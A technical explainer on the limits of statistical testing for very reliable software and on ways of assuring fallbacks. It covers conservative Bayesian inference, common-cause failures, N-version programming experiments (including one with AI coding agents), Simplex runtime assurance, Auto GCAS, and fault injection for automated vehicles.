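*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how much testing it would take to show that a system meets a target like aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If the probability of failure in a ten-hour mission is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

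Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the trend. They took a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six, and assumed that it would keep falling by the same proportion with each fix. The program would then need 23 fixes to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

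Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. They asked what an observer should believe about software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no particular view of the failure rate, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the software has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of lasting another million hours is about one in a thousand.

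An observer could start with a more favourable prior. But in one of their examples, an observer who wants to be 50% confident of a million failure-free hours after a successful 1,000-hour test must already be 46% confident before the test. The test adds only four percentage points, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior.

Littlewood and Strigini considered what else might justify such a strong prior. If all ten of a developer's earlier projects met the target, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh only an 11/12 chance, or 92%, of meeting it. Mathematical proofs apply to a model of the system and its surroundings, and that model may be wrong. Combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the larger system so that nobody has to rely on software to that degree.

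This argument applies less strongly to fallbacks, because they are needed only when the primary fails. If a primary fails once in a million hours, a fallback with a PFD of 0.001 is enough to meet the aviation target, and 2,995 successful tests could support that PFD. Butler and Finelli's own figures also show that systems used less often need less test time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives an input once a month. They thought this optimistic, since slow systems usually take longer to run and somebody has to check each answer. A physical fallback, such as a vehicle's stopping manoeuvre, would take far longer than a tenth of a second to test.

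In practice, the lowest probability of failure on demand (PFD) that testing can demonstrate seems to be about 0.0001. Littlewood and Rushby consider strong statistical evidence feasible down to that level, and the British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite did not let anyone assume a lower PFD for safety-critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, where the PFD must be below 0.0001, while another part of the standard recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) concedes that quantifying software reliability won't always be practical, but argues that engineers should still do it where they can because they may otherwise miss chances to reduce risk.

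### Starting from a partial belief

Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible PFD, and assessors can rarely justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others have worked on, needs only a partial statement of the assessor's beliefs. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer while still fitting that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains the method and applies it to automated vehicles.

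For example, an assessor might be 90% sure from evidence about the design that a fallback's PFD is 0.0001 or lower, and want to become 95% sure that it is 0.001 or lower.

1. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.0001, because a fallback with a lower PFD would be more likely to pass the tests.
2. It puts the other 10% just above 0.001, because those are the unacceptable fallbacks most likely to pass.
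3. After n successes, the odds in favour of the claim are (0.9/0.1) × (0.9999/0.999)^n.
4. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which takes 830 tests.

That is a little over a quarter of the usual 2,995. An assessor who starts 50% sure needs 3,270 tests, and one who starts 10% sure needs 5,710, so the method saves tests only for assessors who are already fairly confident.

The assessor also needs some prior confidence that the fallback's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is lower than the claimed value. If the initial statement is only "90% sure that the PFD is 0.001 or better", the least favourable prior puts 90% probability on a PFD of exactly 0.001 and 10% on a PFD just above it. Tests cannot distinguish these two values, so the probability that the claim is true stays at 90% however many tests the fallback passes.

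If the statement allows the PFD to be as low as zero, a single failure reduces the claim's probability to zero, however many successes come before or after. This happens because the least favourable prior then gives every acceptable fallback a PFD of zero, and one failure rules them all out. Assessors can avoid this by also stating the lowest PFD the fallback could realistically have. Salako and Muhammad's model includes lower limits of this kind.

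The reduction in testing is about the same size for automated vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that fatal events happen less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. With 90% prior confidence in one-tenth of that rate, conservative Bayesian inference reduces the distance to about 83 million miles. This reduction is useful, but it doesn't make road testing a practical way to prove very high reliability. According to Salako and Muhammad, earlier work with the method identified circumstances in which such proof is infeasible.

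Bishop and colleagues propose releasing vehicles in stages. A small fleet drives first, and its safe operation supports a prediction good enough to justify the next, larger stage. This limits how many people are exposed while there is little evidence. The company still needs some reason for confidence before the first stage.

### Two components and the beta factor

If testers can't show that one component is reliable enough, engineers can install two and let either one do the job. Take two of the component from the last section, which has λτ = 0.014 with yearly tests and a PFD of λτ/2 = 0.007. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed t hours after a test is (λt)², and its average over the interval is

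(λτ)²/3 = 0.000065

This is a third more than 0.007 × 0.007 because technicians test both components at the same time, so both are most likely to have failed just before the next test.

Some failures affect both components, for example when the same technician miscalibrates them or the same water floods them. Engineers usually represent this with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables the other as well. Those failures behave like failures of a single component, so they add

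βλτ/2

If 5% of each component's failures come from shared causes (β = 5%), those causes add 0.00035 to the pair's probability of failure on demand (PFD), about five times what independent failures add. The pair's PFD is then about 0.0004, which is 17 times lower than that of one component. If all failures were independent, it would be more than 100 times lower. A third component would reduce the contribution from independent failures to less than one in a million, but if the shared causes disable all three, the total would still be about 0.00035.

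The result therefore depends mostly on β, which is hard to measure. If β is 5%, only one failure in 20 has a shared cause. In Green and Bell's example, 750 devices had 14 dangerous failures in ten years. If those devices had worked in pairs, their owner would have expected fewer than one shared failure in that time.

If both components run the same software, β (the share of a component's failures that also affect the other) is 100% for software errors. In the 2023 UK air traffic failure, the same flight plan caused both the primary system and its backup to shut down.

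### Programs that fail together

One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail on only about three inputs in a trillion.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each work alone to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on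 a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

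Supporters of N-version programming disputed how far the result applied. Knight and Leveson had anticipated several objections in the paper:

- **Students are not professionals.** Many had worked as programmers, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.
- **The students had similar training.** Failures coincided across the two universities as well. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, where independence would have given about two.
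- **The programs were small**, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that few projects could afford to duplicate more than their most critical functions.
- **The programs had too little testing.** They considered 200 unusual radar events a realistic amount. They also pointed out that people had promoted the method as a way of getting by with less reliable versions, even mail-order programs from hobbyists.

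These answers are mostly good, although Knight and Leveson stress that their experiment concerns a single problem. They also counted a program as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, even though only one, the launch decision, was a true output. That makes failures look more common than they would be in use, but it doesn't obviously explain why the failures coincided.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The students made the same mistakes without copying because similar people found the same parts of the problem difficult.

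Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a mathematical model. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is the PFD of one version. Two versions written independently both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², and averaging this gives

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, independently written versions fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose no version ever fails on 99% of inputs, and each version fails 10% of the time on the other 1%. Each version then has a PFD of 0.001, but two versions fail on the same input with probability 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 that independence would give. If one version has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the other version has a 10% chance of failing too.

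Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that teams write using different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two difficulty functions, which can be small, or in principle negative, if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is a reason to have the teams work differently, but someone still has to estimate the covariance.

Testing can't supply that estimate for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see the versions fail together. If they concluded that the versions fail independently, they would estimate about one joint failure in 10 billion hours, a rate a thousand times too low.

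*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Five agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The failures came from a few bugs that recurred across agents and languages, many of them related to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

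Voting still reduced failures about threefold. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. About two thirds of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one input per million. An engineer who assumed independence and multiplied the failure rates would have underestimated the average trio's failure rate by a factor of hundreds.

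### A second channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem of hard inputs by making a different claim about the second program, that it may have no faults at all. Littlewood had worked on the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that these had no errors, so the requirement was a PFD of 0.001 or lower. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might plausibly have no design faults.

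Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault.
2. Assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does.
3. Then the system fails only when A fails and B has a fault.
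4. Whether B has a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so A's failure on a hard demand doesn't make a fault in B any more likely.
5. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

Step 4 works here because a channel with no faults handles even hard demands. It would not work with two ordinary channels, because a hard demand raises the chance that both fail.

However, an assessor doesn't know p_A and p_B, and a reason to doubt one may also be a reason to doubt the other. For instance, the assessor might think it 90% likely that the developers understood the requirements, in which case p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001, and 10% likely that they didn't, in which case the values are 0.01 and 0.1. Multiplying the average p_A by the average p_B gives 0.000012. The correct figure is the average of the products, 0.0001, which is about eight times higher. Nearly all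 of it comes from the possibility that the developers misunderstood the requirements.

Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to put all such shared doubts into one extra term, C, and to assume that if the shared problem exists, the system always fails. The bound becomes

C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's own probabilities that A fails and that B has a fault. They suggest 0.00001 for C, a figure they borrow from the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common-cause failures. If P_A is 0.001 and P_B is 0.01, the system's PFD is at most 0.00002. Showing the same thing by testing the whole system would take about 150,000 failure-free tests.

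Not everyone accepts that C can account for all of the dependence. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, treats the dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels as an open problem. It also considers a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

The assessor also has to justify being 99% sure that B has no faults. If they can justify only 90%, the bound rises to 0.00011 and most of the advantage is lost. A single test failure would prove that B has a fault, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. But no feasible number of successful tests could justify such confidence without other evidence, which has to come from examining the design, including formal proof that the program meets its specification.

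## Formal proofs about switching to a safe controller

A formal proof covers every case in a mathematical model, including cases that no tester would think of. Much of the formal work on fallbacks concerns runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simpler, verified one. Engineers try to prove that if the monitor switches early enough, the system stays safe whatever the complex controller does.

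### Simple software behind complex software

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Sha explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is easy to verify. The programmer lets the fast program rearrange the list but not change its items, sets a time limit, and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, regardless of who or what does the first sort.

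Physical systems are harder because a monitor often can't tell whether a steering command is correct, and nobody can undo the command. But the monitor can check whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the command went ahead. The monitor allows the command if so, and otherwise switches to the simple controller immediately, while that controller can still keep the system safe.

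Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

### The recoverable set

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety rule at that moment. It is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system admissible from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it can no longer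 stop in time.

Take a vehicle that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, with a simple controller that only brakes. If braking starts after a delay of δ and slows the vehicle at a rate of a, the state is recoverable when the distance to the obstacle is at least

vδ + v²/(2a)

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 7.5 + 28.1 = 35.6 m, so the monitor must switch while the obstacle is at least that far away.

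The proof that such a system stays safe is short:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. Before each command from the complex controller, the monitor predicts the state that would follow.
3. If that state is recoverable, the monitor allows the command.
4. If it isn't, the simple controller acts instead. The current state is recoverable, so the next one will be too.
5. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable set.

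Because the proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change that controller without repeating the verification. A company that updates its driving software every two weeks would keep its proof, although it would have to restart its count of successful tests from zero after each update. The proof no longer applies if an update also changes the monitor, the simple controller or the way the vehicle responds.

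Now suppose that the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 2.5 m/s². The monitor switches at 35.6 m, as before. The vehicle travels 7.5 m during the delay and brakes over the remaining 28.1 m, so it reaches the obstacle at

√(15² − 2 × 2.5 × 28.1) ≈ 9 m/s

The vehicle needed 52.5 m to stop. The proof was valid, but it relied on the vehicle being able to brake at 4 m/s², which it could not do on this road. Rechecking the proof would not reveal this problem.

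The designers could assume 2.5 m/s² everywhere, but then the monitor would intervene 17 m earlier than necessary on every dry road. They could also have the vehicle estimate the road's grip as it drives, in which case the proof would depend on that estimate.

### How engineers compute the set

Few systems have a recoverable set as simple as the braking formula. One method is to find a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that never rises while the simple controller is in charge. Hobbs and colleagues work through an object whose position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1, with a controller that sets its acceleration to −x − v. They use

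V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

Under this controller, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², which is negative except when the object is at rest at the centre. Every state with V at or below 1 is within the limits, so an object that starts in one of these states stays within the limits.

These states form an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable, but the monitor would switch in those states anyway. Such caution is typical and gets worse as systems become more complex. If the equations and limits are all linear, engineers can use a standard optimisation method to compute a simple controller and its recoverable set. Nonlinear systems have no such direct method.

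The alternative is to simulate the fallback while the system runs. At each step, a computer predicts what would happen if the simple controller took over. It checks that the predicted path stays within the limits and ends in a state the system can safely stay in, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. This works for more complicated systems, but small errors in the model or the measurements matter more the further ahead the computer has to predict.

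To allow for such errors, the computer can calculate every state the vehicle might reach instead of a single path. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor for vehicles that switches to a safe controller when this set of states touches an obstacle or overlaps the set for another vehicle.

### What the proof leaves to tests

The braking proof assumes that the monitor has correct values for the distance, the delay and the braking rate. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 3 m, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s on a dry road. A delay of 0.7 s instead of 0.5 s has the same effect, because the vehicle travels 3 m further before it brakes. The calculation also assumes a constant speed during the delay. If a faulty complex controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the brakes take effect, the monitor has to switch 41.9 m before the obstacle.

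Engineers have to measure these quantities on the real vehicle. This can be much easier than testing thousands of complete emergencies, because engineers can use a number from a brake test in the proof for every speed and distance. But the proof needs the worst value that will occur in service, and a few tests in good conditions won't find it.

The proof also assumes that the monitor and the simple controller run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three programs share an operating system and the complex controller crashes it, the simple controller stops too. Sha therefore wants engineers to verify that complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it still works under every fault the designers assumed.

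Returning control to the complex controller needs its own rule. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the complex controller may steer straight back towards the danger, and the system can switch back and forth rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out actuators. Some designs therefore keep the fallback in control until the system meets a separate condition or a person has assessed the problem.

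### A fallback for unconscious pilots

The US Air Force uses runtime assurance to stop F-16s from flying into the ground. In its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The system uses a digital terrain map to predict where an escape manoeuvre would take the aircraft. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

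In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot's instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

Its developers tested the system extensively in flight. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009) reports over 2,500 automatic recoveries during 22 years of earlier work on an experimental F-16. A further test campaign ended in 2010 after 103 flights and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010).

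Skoog's test plan had pilots dive towards terrain, including a mountain peak, and let the system recover the aircraft. The team measured the safety margin as available reaction time, the seconds left before a recovery would come too late. They simulated every run beforehand and started with margins of at least four seconds. For selected runs they then reduced the margin to three, two and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. A control room could abort any run.

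One aim of the tests was to measure errors from navigation, terrain data and the autopilot. A proof about the escape manoeuvre would have to assume limits on those errors.

The 1,600 recoveries were not a fair sample of real emergencies, because the crews were alert and had planned each dive. If the sample had been fair and every recovery had succeeded, the results would support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below about 0.002 with 95% confidence.

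#### Keeping it from interfering

The system's design priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. In research on its development, one pilot predicted that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

In 1995, researchers studied how long the system could wait by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation doesn't count as a nuisance.

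The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can select a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. Each of these choices reduces spurious activations but leaves some situations with less protection or none.

#### Its record of saves

The Air Force began fielding the system on F-16s in autumn 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-22 uses a different system.

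These were real demands, including some with an unconscious pilot, so they are evidence about the whole chain from trigger to recovery. But a count of saves leaves out any crashes that the system should have prevented. Even 12 saves with no failures would show only that the PFD is below 0.22, with 95% confidence. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from pilots flying into the ground. Supporting that claim with operating experience alone would take 149 saves in a row.

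### A standard for unmanned aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies runtime assurance to unmanned aircraft. ASTM, a standards organisation, published the first edition in 2017. The standard is meant for aircraft with software that was not developed to the usual aviation rules, such as a machine-learning autopilot or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable.

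The standard surrounds this software with four components that do need full assurance. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, a recovery function keeps the aircraft safe, and a switch selects which output the aircraft follows. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that these components need the same level of assurance that the complex software would have needed. Assuring them takes less work because they are simpler.

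Designers must also show that every condition in which the complex software will operate is covered by a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. If either is missing, they must develop it or prohibit operation in that condition. In the braking example, the designers would have to provide a fallback that works on wet roads or keep the vehicle off them.

F3269 specifies what designers must show, but following it is not a proof. It also doesn't cover hardware and software integration, so designers need other methods to show that the verified program runs properly on the aircraft's computer.

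### Doing without a verified fallback

Some of the best controllers for difficult manoeuvres are too complex to verify, which makes them unsuitable as the simple controller in Simplex. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. Their monitor checks each escape plan when the fallback proposes it, and always keeps one plan that has passed:

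1. The complex controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that starts with this command and then brings the system to lasting safety.
3. The monitor checks the whole plan against a model of the system.
4. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command.
5. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the plan it already has.

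The system therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are wrong, provided it starts with one and the monitor and the model are correct. This guarantee would also hold for a useless monitor that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem. If the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists and the monitor accepts it, the complex controller stays in charge for as long as its commands leave a safe plan available.

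The design was tested in simulations of F-16s crossing a circle from opposite sides. The fallback was a collision avoidance system based on neural networks and designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, it let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. When the monitor checked its plans against a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

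The result with 15 F-16s shows how much the method relies on its model. The simulated aircraft exceeded the required distance by only six inches, far less than the expected error in a real aircraft's position. The method can allow for uncertainty by calculating all reachable states, which took about two milliseconds in a simpler simulation with seven robots. Mehmood and colleagues did not do this for the F-16s, and they describe such calculations as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

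Simulation speed is another limit. The test laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. If checks ran out of time, the system would remain safe but spend more time following stored plans.

Later work combines advance calculation with checks at run time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that calculate the switching rule in advance and look only one step ahead. These designs need little computing power but can be overcautious. Other designs use a stored recoverable set where possible and try to prove safety during operation only when the next step would leave that set.

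### Safe commands that lead nowhere

A command can be safe at every moment and still leave no good way to continue. For example, a robotaxi might enter a long tunnel without any risk of collision, but if its fallback is to pull over onto the hard shoulder and the tunnel has none, it can't use that fallback until it reaches the far end.

Tsai and Hariri (2026) study a similar problem in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. Their simulated car must pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget. They inject faults into the car's high-level commands to make it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste fuel, without necessarily causing a collision.

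Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or unable to finish its mission. A fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane. Tsai and Hariri ran this monitor and five alternatives through 108 simulated drives each. The results for four of the six were:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Drives with restricted-area violations |
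|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel, so it detected none of the mission faults. The monitor that checked only the current state is a more informative comparison. It detected 41% of the faults, but often too late to help, and the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor.

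Looking further ahead also reduced interventions. When the monitor predicted one step ahead, the car completed 52% of its missions and used the fallback about 17 times per drive. With four steps, it completed 72% and used the fallback about five times. In drives without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far it looked ahead. These percentages are uncertain because they appear to be averages over only six drives per setting.

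The 95% confidence intervals for 44% and 73% don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real within this simulation. But all the drives came from three road layouts and three random seeds. Tsai and Hariri also designed both the monitor and the faults, so the gain might be smaller on faults someone else chose.

Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 drives in which their own system failed. The fallback had activated in all 30, and 24 involved a failure of basic driving safety. In nine, the monitor had detected the mission fault late or not at all. They conclude that the main weakness was the fallback's limited ability to recover, especially in dense traffic. The monitor's design may have contributed, because it predicts where the planner's command would lead but not whether the fallback could cope if it took over, which is the test that defines the recoverable set in Simplex.

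## Fault injection and track tests of automated vehicles

A proof about an automated vehicle's fallback applies to the real vehicle only if the vehicle senses, reacts and brakes as the model predicts. Engineers can check much of this by fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a fault and record how the vehicle responds. Fault injection can also test whether the vehicle detects the fault and triggers the fallback by itself, which pressing a stop button on a test track does not test.

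### How to inject a fault

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Engineers choose a fault, such as a dead sensor or a late message.
2. They choose where it occurs, for example between a camera and the software that recognises objects.
3. They choose when it starts and how long it lasts.
4. They run the same drive with and without the fault.
5. They check whether the fallback engaged, whether it did so in time, and whether the vehicle ended in an acceptable state.

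The run without the fault shows what the fault changed. It also reveals any spurious activation.

Some faults are much easier for a vehicle to detect than others. A lost sensor sends nothing, so its failure is obvious. A frozen sensor keeps sending its last reading, and each reading looks normal on its own. A delayed message accurately reports where things were a moment ago. If an actuator is dead, the computer sends the right command but the brakes or steering don't respond, so the vehicle needs another way to stop. Losing the network may not affect the driving until the vehicle needs help from a remote operator.

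When a fault is injected matters as much as which fault it is. As in the braking example for runtime assurance, a car driving at 15 m/s towards a stopped lorry needs 35.6 m to stop, including half a second of delay. Its distance sensor freezes, and a monitor takes one second to notice that the reading has stopped changing. If the sensor freezes when the lorry is 60 m away, the monitor reacts at 45 m and the car stops with about 9 m to spare. If the sensor freezes at 40 m, the monitor reacts at 25 m and the car hits the lorry at about 9 m/s. The fallback engages equally quickly in both runs, so a test that recorded only whether it engaged would count both as passes.

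In Tsai and Hariri's simulation, a car had to complete missions despite faulty commands. They specified each fault by its type, trigger, duration, severity and expected hazard. In the mild version of one fault, the car approaches a required checkpoint late, and in the severe version it bypasses the checkpoint. Writing down the expected hazard in advance is good practice because it stops testers from deciding after the run what counts as a failure.

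Their results also show why the number of activations is a poor measure of success. One of the monitors they tested, which was designed to avoid collisions, used the fallback about 50 times per drive, more than any other. It detected none of the mission faults, and the car completed 40% of its missions, compared with 44% when it had no monitor. (That difference is well within the margin of error.)

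### Random and guided injection

The simplest way to choose faults is at random, but most random faults are harmless. Suppose that an hour-long drive contains one second in which a frozen sensor would cause a crash. A freeze at a random moment has a 1 in 3,600 chance of starting in that second, so engineers would need about 10,800 runs for a 95% chance of hitting it. If they instead calculate the car's safety margin throughout the drive and inject the fault where the margin is smallest, they might find the crash on the first run.

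DriveFI, a 2019 tool that Tsai and Hariri cite as one of the models for their experiment, automated this kind of search. It used machine learning to select the faults and situations most likely to endanger the vehicle. Its developers reported that it found safety-critical faults within hours, while weeks of random injection found none. Tsai and Hariri chose by hand where to activate their faults, placing them near checkpoints, at the edges of restricted areas and where fuel was limited.

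Guided injection is better for finding weaknesses to fix, but it can't show how often those weaknesses would matter because it targets bad moments. In the example, a guided search might produce a crash on every run, although only one random freeze in 3,600 would cause one. Random injection can estimate that frequency, even when it causes no crashes. If none of 10,800 random freezes caused a crash, engineers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 3,600 would.

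Both methods need somewhere to inject the fault, and finding it may become harder as designs change. Many automated vehicles have separate software for recognising objects, predicting their movements and planning a path, so engineers can corrupt the data passed between them. In an end-to-end design, a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Engineers can still blind a camera or disable the brakes of such a vehicle, but there may be no internal "distance to the lorry" for them to freeze. Japan raised the regulatory problems of these designs in a paper for a UN meeting in October 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's concerns include poor visibility into how the model reaches decisions and difficulty in reproducing its behaviour. If engineers can't reproduce a run, they will struggle to tell which differences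 the fault caused.

### Simulation, test bench and track

Engineers can inject the same fault in three settings, with more real equipment in each:

| Setting | What is real | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Often only the driving software | Thousands of repeatable runs, including crashes | The models of sensors, tyres and brakes may be wrong |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The vehicle's computers, and sometimes its brakes or steering | Real timing, wiring and restarts | The road and most sensor data are still simulated |
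| Track | The whole vehicle | Real braking, grip and sensing | Few runs, in staged surroundings |

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the vehicle's real computers to a simulated world on a test bench. They can unplug a cable or cut the power instead of simulating the fault. This can expose wrong assumptions about timing. If engineers simulated a standby computer that takes over in 0.1 s, but the real one needs 0.9 s, a car at 15 m/s travels 12 m farther without control than in the simulation.

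Track tests are too slow to cover many situations. At 20 runs a day, the 299 successes needed to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.01 would take 15 days for one fault in one situation. Five faults at four speeds on wet and dry roads make 40 combinations, which would take almost 600 days. Engineers therefore do better to check the simulation with a few track runs. Suppose the simulation predicts a braking distance of 28.1 m from 15 m/s and the real car needs 31 m. In the real car, every simulated stop from that speed with less than 2.9 m to spare would have been a collision. One set of brake tests can correct thousands of simulated results, as long as the simulation's only error is in braking.

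### Why injected faults are not a sample of real ones

A success rate from fault injection depends on which faults the engineers chose. Suppose they inject five kinds of fault 100 times each, and the fallback fails only in ten of the frozen-sensor runs. It has passed 490 of 500 tests, or 98%. Its readiness would be 99.8% if frozen sensors caused 2% of real demands on the fallback, but 94% if they caused 60%. The tests don't measure how often each fault occurs in service, so they can't establish which figure is right.

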